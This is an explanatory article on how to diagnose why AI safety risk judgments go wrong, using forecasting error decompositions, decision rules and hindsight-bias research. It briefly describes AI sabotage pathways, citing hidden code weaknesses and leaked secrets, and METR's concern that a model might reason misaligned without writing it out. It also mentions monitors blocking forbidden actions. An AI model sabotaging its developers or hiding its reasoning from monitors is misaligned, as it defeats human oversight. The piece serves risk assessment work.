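# Why AI safety judgments go wrong, and how to tell the causes apart

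## What makes a safety judgment wrong

A safety judgment is a recorded conclusion about how dangerous an AI system is or whether a safeguard is sufficient, together with the decision based on it. AI companies make these judgments before they release a system and while their own staff use it, and outside evaluators review some of them. Some of these judgments prove wrong. An incident occurs that the assessors had thought unlikely, or a company pays for protection against a danger that did not exist.

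A retrospective is a structured review of a past judgment by people who know how things turned out. Its main task is attribution, which means assigning the error, in whole or in part, to one or more causes. The assessors may have had a faulty risk model or made a bad choice given what they believed, or a factor unknown to them may have affected the outcome.

"Model" here means a risk model, not an AI model such as Claude or GPT. A risk model is the assessors' picture of how harm could happen and how likely it is, and a "bad model" is an error in that picture. An AI system can behave exactly as its developers expected even when their risk model is wrong, for instance because they forgot that criminals would use the system too.

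### The estimate and the decision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a detailed example of a safety judgment in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage risk here means the risk that the AI, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

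Anthropic based the phrase on a risk model. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it probably had no dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations. It then examined nine pathways to harm, including planting hidden weaknesses in code and leaking the company's secrets, and assessed the obstacles to each.

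The phrase is an estimate, and an estimate does not settle what anyone should do. No formal decision depended on this one, because Opus 4 had not reached the level of capability at which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, would require such an argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) introduced the document in a post, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They explained that they called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because a safety case implies that the risk meets a level fixed in advance, and they were only describing the level of risk as they saw it.

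In their 1983 "Red Book", the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, urged regulators to make this same separation by keeping risk assessment distinct from risk management. Assessment covers the scientific findings and the judgments built into them, while management adds the political, economic and social considerations involved in deciding what to do.

A retrospective has to examine both the risk estimate and the decision, because a company can get either one right and the other wrong. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and that it had no plan to release an internal model called "Model 2" (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Whether "low" was the right estimate is a separate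 question from whether Anthropic was right to hold the model back.

### An invented example

Suppose a lab is about to give an AI system access to its internal computers. The lab estimates a 2% chance of a serious incident. A precaution that would fully prevent the incident costs 1 unit, and the incident would cost 30 units.

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) sets out the usual rule for such cases and applies it to weather forecasts. If an event has probability p and would cause a loss L, a precaution that costs C is worth taking when p × L exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/L. Here C/L is 1/30, so the precaution is worth taking above about 3.3%. At 2% the expected loss is 0.6 units, less than the 1 unit the precaution costs. The lab therefore skips the precaution, and the incident happens.

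To find the cause, a reviewer substitutes other probabilities for the lab's 2% and checks whether the decision would have changed. The substitution test has three steps:

1. Put in what the lab itself believed. If the people in charge privately thought the chance was 5% and skipped the precaution anyway, they acted against their own figures. This is a bad choice.
2. Put in what careful analysts would have concluded from the same evidence. If they would have arrived at 5%, the lab's decision was reasonable given its belief, but the belief was not. The risk model was at fault.
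3. If careful analysts would also have arrived at 2%, neither the risk model nor the choice explains the incident. What remains is an unknown factor or chance.

The steps match a distinction from moral philosophy. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, recounts Derek Parfit's view that an act can be wrong relative to the agent's beliefs, the available evidence, or the facts. Someone who lets a baby keep a sweet that turns out to contain poison acts wrongly only relative to the facts. If the wrapper carries a poison warning and the person fails to realize the sweet is poisonous, the act is also wrong relative to the evidence. Someone who snatches the sweet out of spite, believing it harmless, acts wrongly relative to their beliefs even though they save the baby.

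The essay also points out that a judgment can change depending on whether the judge means "the evidence available" or "the evidence available to her." The same problem arises in a lab. If an engineer's written warning never reached the people making the estimate, a reviewer who counts it as evidence the lab held will find a faulty risk model, while a reviewer who doesn't will find an unknown factor. Reviewers should therefore write down which evidence they are counting before they run the test.

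A risk model can contain an error that didn't cause the outcome. Suppose the lab estimated the risk at 2%, and careful analysts would have said 3% from the same evidence. The lab misread its evidence, but 3% is still below the threshold, so it would have skipped the precaution anyway. Errors can also cause an outcome in combination. If a better reading of the evidence would have added one percentage point and a further search another, either alone would have given 3% and left the decision unchanged. Both together would have given 4% and reversed it, so the misreading and the incomplete search jointly caused the outcome.

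American negligence law uses the same comparison of burden and risk. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its severity. A barge had broken from its moorings in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk. Its attendant, who could have called for help, had been away for 21 hours. Hand considered what the owner could reasonably have expected in a crowded wartime harbor, where tugs were constantly moving barges, rather than treating the sinking as proof of negligence. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The careful analysts in the substitution test play a similar role to Hand's reasonable owner.

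Real safety judgments seldom come with numbers like these. Nobody can compare "very low but not negligible" with a threshold of 3.3%, and Anthropic said it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. It did list the claims its conclusion depended on, each with an example of something that would undermine it. One claim was that its alignment audit, a set of tests of the AI's goals and conduct, could detect dangerous goals. That claim would be in doubt if an audited AI attempted an unexpected and egregiously misaligned action. Even without a precise probability, a reviewer can use such a list to ask which claim failed and whether the evidence at the time supported it.

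### Unknown factors and chance

When the first two steps of the test reveal no fault, the remaining possibilities are a factor that a reasonable search would have found, a factor that no search would have found, and chance.

Many unknown factors are findable. *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management* (Browning and Ramasesh, MIT Sloan Management Review) describes many supposed unknowns as "things no one has bothered to find out". *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects* (Browning, 2019) adds that investigations of major catastrophes often find that someone on the project knew the key fact, but it never reached the people in charge. Other surprises come from interactions between parts that people understood well enough separately. In the invented example, suppose a week of testing would have revealed a way around the lab's access controls and raised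 the estimate to 6%. Then the factor was findable, and the lab should have looked for it if a week of testing was reasonable to ask.

There is no exact rule for how much to search for risks. Browning compares the decision to choosing how much insurance to buy, and suggests stopping when a normal amount of effort across all the likely places turns up nothing. More complex or faster-changing projects deserve a longer search. A short list of identified risks does not by itself show that a project is safe. Browning asks students which of two similar projects is riskier, one with 100 identified risks or one with none, and says that many executives wrongly pick the first.

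Reviewers can be too quick to call a factor "findable". A reader replying to Browning warned about "predicting the past", or assuming people could have anticipated an event simply because it happened. Browning accepted the danger but answered that often somebody did know at the time. In a retrospective, a memo, a test result or a colleague's warning from before the incident is therefore much better evidence that a factor was findable than a reviewer's feeling that it was obvious.

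Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management*, similarly sorts extreme surprises into events unknown to everyone, events unknown to the assessors but known to others, and events the assessors knew of but judged too improbable to matter. If the assessors considered a danger and dismissed it, it was not an unknown factor, and the question is whether the evidence justified dismissing it. By contrast, Anthropic gave a general warning when it wrote that it did not believe the space of sabotage risks was "deeply understood". The warning means that unknown factors may exist, not that Anthropic had considered whichever one eventually turns up.

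Chance differs from both kinds of unknown factor because the assessors may have missed nothing. If the true probability was 2%, the lab's estimate was correct, and the incident would still happen one time in fifty. Unfindable factors and chance together make up irreducible surprise, the part of an error that no feasible analysis at the time could have removed. Forecasting theorists divide errors more exactly.

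### What an outcome can prove

A bad outcome does not prove a bad decision. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". A bet should be judged by its stakes and odds. Poker players call judging a decision by its outcome "resulting", as the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) notes. It is a mistake because a player who makes the right call with a 51% chance of winning will still lose almost half the time. The habit is hard to avoid. People who know an outcome tend to see it as more foreseeable than it was (hindsight bias) and to rate the decision by how it turned out (outcome bias).

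Outcomes can still be useful evidence, and Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate uses. First, an outcome can help a reviewer guess what the decision makers knew if there is no better record. This matters most when the decision makers have a motive to mislead the reviewer. Second, in a series of similar decisions, outcomes help correct the probabilities for next time.

A single outcome is usually weak evidence about whether a probability estimate was right. Suppose the hypothetical lab estimated a 2% chance of an incident, and a reviewer starts out thinking the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. If the incident happens, the probability that the true chance was 6% rises from 50% to 75%, which still leaves a 25% probability that the lab was right. If it doesn't happen, the probability of the 6% figure falls only to about 49%.

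A good outcome therefore proves even less. In early 2026 Anthropic again used the words "very low but not negligible", this time for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is a fair use of an outcome, because problems have more chances to appear in weeks of public use than in one day. But the lack of major incidents is much weaker evidence about dangers that are rare, slow or hard to see.

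A good outcome can also hide a bad decision. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organizations learn less readily from near misses, when luck helped avert a failure, than from obvious failures. If the invented lab had believed the probability was 5%, skipped the precaution and been lucky, its decision would have been just as bad, but probably nobody would have reviewed it.

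A correct conclusion can rest on weak reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorsed Anthropic's overall estimate for Opus 4 but disagreed with part of the argument. METR thought the model could in theory do significant misaligned reasoning without writing it out, in which case the tests might not make it obvious. METR considered this unlikely and changed its confidence only slightly. A reviewer who checked only whether a catastrophe had followed would miss this kind of weakness, and the next assessment might depend on the same reasoning.

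### Missed dangers and false alarms

The lab can also err by doing too much. Suppose it puts the chance at 5% and takes the precaution, while careful analysts would have said 2%. The lab has spent 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.6 units. The substitution test works the same way on this false alarm. It shows that the risk model was at fault and that the choice was sound given the lab's belief.

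False alarms are harder to detect than missed dangers. The precaution in the example prevents every incident, so nothing happens whether the true chance was 2% or 20%. The absence of incidents is therefore no evidence that the lab was too cautious. To judge whether it was, a reviewer has to re-examine the evidence the lab had, or look at similar cases in which nobody took the precaution.

A false alarm can also do more harm than one unnecessary precaution, because people comply less when warnings often come to nothing. Roulston and Smith (2004) allowed for this effect in their analysis of weather warnings, where it can be better to issue a warning only at a probability somewhat above C/L. A safety team whose colleagues have stopped listening to it may be in a similar position, although compliance is less of a concern for a team that can order a precaution directly.

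### Why the cause matters

Each cause calls for a different repair, and the wrong repair can be expensive. Suppose the invented lab faces the same decision fifty times, and taking the precaution every time would cost 50 units. Without the precaution, the lab should expect one incident, costing 30 units, if the true chance is 2%, and two and a half incidents, costing 75, if it is 5%. A lab that mistakes bad luck for a faulty risk model will therefore overpay by 20 units on average by taking the precaution, and one that dismisses a faulty risk model as bad luck will lose 25 by skipping it.

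| Cause | What to repair |
|---|---|
| Faulty risk model | How assessors gather and interpret evidence, and who checks their reasoning |
| Bad choice | Who decides, under what rules and with what incentives |
| Findable unknown factor | Where the lab searches, and how warnings reach the people in charge |
| Unfindable unknown factor | Monitoring, the ability to respond quickly, and spare resources |
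| Chance | Nothing in the judgment itself, unless the lab can no longer afford the bet |

A lab whose managers ignore its existing forecasts won't benefit from better ones, and stricter rules for managers won't help if the numbers they receive are wrong. Browning recommends that projects hold one reserve for the specific risks they have identified and a general one for everything else, including surprises that nobody can name in advance.

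## How theory divides forecasting error

The substitution test compares a lab's estimate with the one careful analysts would have made from the same evidence. For a single judgment, a reviewer has to argue for what the analysts' estimate would have been, but with a long series the reviewer can calculate part of the answer. The reviewer can use the outcomes to check whether the lab's estimates ran too low and whether they separated dangerous cases from safe ones. Forecasting researchers divide the total error in several ways, and each matches some of the causes of a wrong judgment better than others.

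### The Brier score and its three parts

Most of this work starts from a score that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. An estimate of 2% scores 0.0004 if nothing happens and 0.9604 if there is an incident. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that the score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. A lab that believes the risk is 5% but writes down 2% should expect to score 0.0009 worse.

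In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, a reviewer first groups the forecasts by the probability stated.

- Reliability is the average squared difference between the stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. It measures calibration, and despite its name a low value is good.
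- Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It is high when the forecasts sort cases into groups with very different risks.
- Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

Suppose a lab has made 100 judgments, with these results:

| Lab's estimate | Judgments | Incidents | Actual frequency |
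|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

There were 16 incidents overall, so uncertainty is 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.1344. Reliability is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.40)² = 0.004. Resolution is 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.16)² + 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.16)² = 0.0144. The Brier score is therefore 0.004 − 0.0144 + 0.1344 = 0.124.

The lab underestimated the risk in both groups, but correcting this would only improve its score from 0.124 to 0.120. The remaining 0.120 comes from cases that received the same estimate but turned out differently. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives Murphy's formula by first separating out this variation, then writing it as uncertainty minus resolution. The lab can reduce this variation only by distinguishing its cases more finely. Its forecasts still did better than a constant forecast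 of 16%, which would have scored 0.1344.

A forecasting error can add little to the reliability term and still lead to a serious mistake. If the true risk is 6% and the invented lab says 2%, the error adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. But the lab's precaution was worth taking if the risk was above 3.3%, so the lab would skip a precaution it should take.

Resolution ignores whether forecasts point toward the right outcome. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time. These forecasts have the highest possible resolution because they separate the two outcomes perfectly, and the error appears entirely in the reliability term.

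Murphy's formula can't explain the error in a single forecast. If a lab makes one forecast, giving an incident a 2% chance, and the incident happens, the overall frequency is 1, so uncertainty and resolution are both zero. The formula then attributes the whole score of 0.9604 to poor calibration, even if 2% was the correct probability.

### Bias, information and noise

Two labs can be equally badly calibrated, one because it always guesses too low and the other because its guesses are randomly too low or too high. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separate these errors with their BIN model.

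They start by imagining a universe of signals, meaning every past and future fact that bears on whether an event will happen. Signals for the event are positive, signals against it are negative, and the event happens if their sum is positive. For an AI release, a test in which the system tried to get around its access controls would be a positive signal for an incident, and a security upgrade would be a negative one. The universe also includes a mistake that an employee will make next month, though nobody can observe it yet.

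Forecasters see only some of these signals. Information measures how much the relevant signals they use reveal about the outcome. Noise is any variation in judgment unrelated to the outcome, such as reactions to irrelevant signals. Bias is a consistent tendency to read the signals as pointing too high or too low.

Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. The table adds each forecaster's expected Brier score.

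| What the forecaster has to go on | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fact that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| The result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| A false belief that heads comes up 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| An unrelated toss, mistaken for the first one | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The second forecaster gives each forecast as often as the fourth does, but the second's forecasts vary with the outcome, which is information, while the fourth's vary independently of it, which is noise. Murphy's formula would include both the false belief and the unrelated toss in its reliability term.

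Information and noise can also occur together. A forecaster who hears the results of two tosses, without realizing that only one of them counts, will say 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The variance of these forecasts is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is information and 0.125 is noise. This forecaster scores 0.250, no better than somebody who knew nothing and always said 50%.

For real forecasts, the model represents the total of all signals as a number Z\*, which follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The mean of Z\* is set by the base rate, which is how often events of this type occur. Each forecaster also has a number Z, their own reading of the signals they saw. The three components are:

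- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Information runs from 0 to 1, and a forecaster with information of 1 and no bias or noise would know every outcome in advance. The forecaster turns Z into a probability with the formula Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If the base rate is 6% and a lab with no information or noise always says 2%, its bias is about −0.5. The same bias would turn a 50% base rate into a forecast of 31%. Satopää and colleagues chose this scale because it has no upper or lower limit. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so a large bias limits how much forecasts can vary, which makes bias and noise hard to separate.

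The model also assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both, and their forecasts would be indistinguishable from those of unbiased, noise-free people with less information. For example, the forecasts of someone with information of 0.4 and noise of 0.4 who made this correction would look like those of someone with information of 0.2 and no noise.

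Satopää and colleagues estimate the components by comparing two groups of people who forecast the same events. Roughly, bias appears as forecasts that are too high or too low on average, information as forecasts that are higher for events that go on to happen, and noise as variation unrelated to the outcome. The method starts by treating every combination of values as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best fit the forecasts and outcomes. It reports a range of plausible values for each component.

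The last step is to divide the difference in Brier score between the two groups among the components. Each component's share depends on the order in which the components are changed. Suppose one group has no information and extreme noise, and scores 0.5, while another predicts perfectly and scores 0. Giving the first group full information changes nothing while the noise remains, so the whole improvement is attributed to removing the noise afterwards. If the noise is removed first, the score falls to 0.25, and information accounts for the remaining 0.25. Satopää and colleagues average over all possible orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value, which attributes three quarters of the difference to noise and one quarter to information. The method also suits the case of the invented lab whose misreading and incomplete search reversed its decision only in combination, and it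 assigns half the blame to each.

The estimates depend on having many comparable events. The model assumes that forecasters within a group are interchangeable and that events are independent, with the same base rate and the same average levels of bias, information and noise. In simulations with 100 questions, the typical error in the estimates was always below 0.14, and mild violations of the assumptions made them only slightly worse. Satopää and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment in which people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated game. Some participants saw more rounds, some saw rounds with random errors, and some saw rounds with errors that all went in one direction. The model correctly detected each change.

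An AI company is unlikely to have 100 independent safety judgments with known outcomes. Its judgments often concern successive versions of one system, and may all rely on the same alignment audit. Satopää and colleagues warn that strongly dependent events would need an adapted model. They also say that separating bias from noise in a forecast of a single event is "difficult, arguably impossible". Someone reviewing a single incident therefore can't use BIN to calculate how much bias and noise each contributed to the error, but can still use its categories to decide what to look for.

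### How BIN matches the causes of a wrong judgment

Bias and noise both mainly indicate a faulty risk model. A biased lab needs to find out what it consistently misreads, and a noisy one needs a more consistent procedure, such as averaging several independent estimates. The distinction matters because in forecasting tournaments, reducing noise improved accuracy more than reducing bias did.

The word "overconfident" can cause confusion because it commonly describes two different errors. A lab whose estimates of danger are always too low is biased in BIN's terms, while forecasts that are too extreme in both directions count as noise.

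Missing information corresponds to an unknown factor, but BIN doesn't show whether anyone could have found it. A test result that sat unread in another department and an event that hadn't happened yet both lower the information score. If a second group with the same access used more information to forecast the same events, at least that much was available to find.

An unknown factor can also look like bias. If a lab never considers that criminals might use its systems, all its estimates will be too low by a similar amount, and a reviewer who uses BIN to compare them with outcomes will classify the error as bias. To distinguish this oversight from a misreading of evidence, the reviewer has to read what the assessors wrote.

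BIN evaluates only estimates, so it has no category for bad choices. A lab could correctly estimate a risk at 5%, skip a precaution worth taking at any risk above 3.3%, and still score well. A choice can also look like a forecasting error. If staff believe the risk is 5% but report 2% to avoid delaying a release, their reports will show bias, and training them to estimate better won't help. When top forecasters in a tournament gave forecasts of zero shortly before questions closed, Satopää and colleagues suspected they were misreporting their beliefs to improve their chance of winning.

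### Ignorance and chance

BIN measures information against omniscience, which is too high a standard for judging anybody. Engineers and statisticians instead distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Somebody might give 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the second.

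A single decision often involves both kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) give the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether he was inside was mainly an epistemic question, because he was either there or not, while the raid's success was mainly aleatory. Similarly, when a company releases an AI system, the system either already has a dangerous goal or doesn't, but whether a user triggers the resulting behavior in the first week depends partly on chance.

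A single probability doesn't show this difference. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes a structure with an average strength of 50 and an average load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If engineers know both averages exactly, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about 0.27%. If they know only that the average strength is between 45 and 55, the chance could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 1%. An AI lab's estimate of "2%" may likewise be a well-measured frequency or the middle of a very wide range, so a reviewer should find out which it is.

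Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeler doesn't. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, make the same argument with a coin toss. People normally treat a toss as random, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance.

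The choice of model matters a great deal in a retrospective. Suppose a lab treats each session with an AI system as having a 2% chance of a security breach. After an incident, its engineers discover that the breach happens whenever a particular error message appears, which is in 2% of sessions. A reviewer who uses the lab's original model will see the incident as bad luck, while one who uses the engineers' new model will see it as a predictable result of the error message and blame the lab for missing the connection.

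They have to ask whether the lab could have built the better model in time to settle the disagreement. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an experiment could reduce, so the division depends on which experiments are available. By this standard, the uncertainty was reducible if the lab had logs of error messages and a day to search them, but not if the tool that revealed the pattern didn't exist until later.

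Two categories may also be too few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use this pair of words for several different quantities, including how uncertain a prediction is, how much it would change with more data, and how well it performs.

### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, studied a large, well-documented forecasting failure. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict American teenagers' school grades at age 15. They had 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age 9, and they could learn from the age-15 grades of 2,121 children. The best attempt scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

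To explain the result, Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here X is the recorded information, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which remains because children with identical data still get different grades. The second term is learning error, the squared difference between the prediction and the true average for children with the same data. If a lab predicts a 2% incident rate for a type of case whose true rate is 6%, the irreducible error is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564 and the learning error is (0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0016.

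The team then interviewed 40 of the families to see where the irreducible error came from. They chose many children whose grades had been far above or below the prediction, and some whose grades had matched it. The person leading each interview didn't know the child's grades or the prediction, which reduced the risk of steering the conversation toward an explanation.

The interviews revealed three sources of error. First, some events happened after data collection ended. One girl's father died, and a boy whose predicted grade average was 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he took online classes in the basement and often played video games. Second, the survey didn't ask about some facts it could have recorded. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because she had a network of helpers, including an elderly neighbor who got her ready for school. Third, some measurements were crude.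 A girl who fought physically with her mother could only tick "not very close", the same answer children with much milder problems would give.

"Irreducible" is therefore a misleading word in a retrospective. It means that nobody could reduce the error using the data they had, even if better data were easy to get. Lola's neighbor would count as a findable unknown factor under the substitution test. Only the later events come close to being irreducible surprises, and a lab can limit even those surprises by reassessing a risk every month rather than once at release.

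Learning error doesn't always mean that somebody reasoned badly. If the true incident rate is 4%, a lab that runs 50 independent tests has a 13% chance of seeing no incidents. A lab that sees none might reasonably conclude that the risk is lower than 4%, and careful analysts with the same results would make the same mistake. *Applications of the bias-variance decomposition to human forecasting* (Kane and Broomell, 2020) recommends treating human beliefs as the result of learning from noisy data. A reviewer should then ask whether the lab ran enough tests for the decision it faced.

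Lundberg and colleagues point out that "more data" can mean more cases or more facts about each case. Adding cases reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding facts about each case reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because there are more combinations to learn about from the same number of cases. A lab that doubles the number of safety tests without having seen more incidents may therefore know more about each system but still have little idea which results predict harm.

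Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling outcomes unpredictable on evidence like this. They argue that an error is irreducible only relative to the information available, and that nobody can know whether better data or methods would remove more of it. Their argument implies that finding an ignored warning can show an error was reducible, but failing to find one doesn't prove it was irreducible. A reviewer who calls an error irreducible should therefore say where they looked for warnings.

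### What one failure shows

These divisions work best when applied to many judgments, but a retrospective usually begins with one incident. How much the reviewer can learn from it depends on what they believed beforehand and which other judgments they count.

Suppose a lab regularly estimates a 2% risk of an incident. A reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that these estimates are calibrated and a 20% chance that the lab is badly overconfident and the true rate is 20%. Then an incident happens. The probability that the lab was calibrated and had an incident is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, and the probability that it was overconfident and had one is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The reviewer's belief in overconfidence should therefore rise from 20% to 0.04 / (0.016 + 0.04), or about 71%.

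Suppose the incident was the only one in ten similar judgments. The chance of exactly one incident in ten is 16.7% for a calibrated lab and 26.8% for an overconfident one. The probability that the lab is overconfident becomes (0.2 × 0.268) / (0.2 × 0.268 + 0.8 × 0.167), or 29%. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| Evidence | Belief that the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
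| One judgment, one incident | 71% |
| Ten judgments, no incidents | 3% |
| Ten judgments, one incident | 29% |
| Ten judgments, two incidents | 83% |

Each of the nine uneventful judgments is weak evidence, but together they make a large difference. An incident multiplies the odds of overconfidence by ten, while an uneventful judgment multiplies them by about 0.82, so it takes eleven or twelve uneventful judgments to cancel out one incident.

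A lab that investigates only its failures discards this evidence. It will tend to conclude repeatedly that its risk models are faulty, and may take precautions it doesn't need. A failure is also weaker evidence of overconfidence if the case was selected because it failed. If a reviewer knows only that at least one of ten judgments ended in an incident, the probability they assign to overconfidence should be 55%, not 71%. If it was at least one of a hundred, the probability should be 22%, hardly more than at the start, because even a calibrated lab would probably have had an incident by then. Reviewers should therefore count all comparable judgments before they interpret one, and examine some successes as closely as the failures.

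The percentages depend on the starting assumptions. If the reviewer's alternative to 2% were 6% instead of 20%, a single incident would raise the belief in overconfidence from 20% to only 43%. The calculation for ten judgments also assumes that they are similar and that, once the true rate is known, one outcome doesn't help predict another. Ten estimates about the same AI system in the same week would be weaker evidence than ten spread over several systems.

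Even so, the outcomes are linked from the reviewer's point of view, because they all depend on the same unknown rate. Before any incident, the reviewer puts the chance of an incident in the next judgment at 5.6%. After one incident, that rises to about 15%. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can create this kind of dependence between events, and that analysts may overlook it. Someone who treated two judgments as unrelated 5.6% risks would put the chance of incidents in both at about 0.3%, when it is 0.8%. If a company's estimates share a faulty risk model, its failures will tend to cluster.

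None of these figures shows what caused the error. A lab whose true incident rate is 20% may have misread its evidence, or it may have lacked a fact that nobody could have found.

### Precautions that remove the evidence

The calculation works because incidents are more likely under one hypothesis than the other. A precaution that prevents every incident removes this difference, which is why the invented lab's false alarm was so hard to detect.

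When a precaution is partly effective, outcomes still give some evidence about whether a risk estimate was right, though not much. Suppose a lab estimates a 20% risk, and a reviewer thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. Without a precaution, ten judgments with no incidents would reduce the reviewer's belief in the 20% figure from 50% to 12%. With a precaution that stops nine incidents in ten, the same record would reduce it only to 45%.

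This makes a lab's record lopsided. The lab takes precautions when its risk estimates are high but not when they are low, so only the low estimates are tested against what happens without precautions. The lab can learn from outcomes that a 2% estimate should have been 6%, but not that a 20% estimate should have been 2%. Including the high estimates in a Brier score would be worse than leaving them out, because every successful precaution would count as a forecast of danger that didn't come true, and an accurate lab would appear to be raising false alarms.

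The lab can avoid part of the problem by also forecasting something the precaution doesn't prevent. If a monitor blocks and records forbidden actions, the lab can estimate how often the AI system will attempt one, then check the estimate against the log. This tests only part of the risk model, since not every blocked attempt would have caused harm. If the precaution is to deny the system access altogether, there are no attempts to count. The lab could then run the system in a simulated network, or grant access in a few cases where an incident would do little damage. Both methods produce outcomes to compare with the forecast, but the lab has to judge whether the system would behave the same way when it could do serious damage.

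## Experiments on judging decisions after the outcome is known

The substitution test requires a reviewer to work out what careful analysts would have concluded before an incident, but the reviewer already knows it happened. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on whether people can set such knowledge aside. People mostly can't, and the resulting errors lead reviewers to reach some verdicts on past judgments more often than they should.

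### Hindsight bias

The best-known experiments date from 1975 and are described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. Fischhoff gave about 370 students at Israeli universities short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence stating how the event had ended. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four were false.

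Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% from students who didn't know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its perceived odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

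The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one class, students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7 on average, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1. A reviewer who reads a lab's files knowing what happened next could make the same mistake, and see a clear warning in one ambiguous test result among hundreds.

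Fischhoff then tested whether people could undo the effect. Another 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. Knowing the ending still raised their answers for it by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than before. A further 94 students had a task closer to a reviewer's. They guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the ending. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't.

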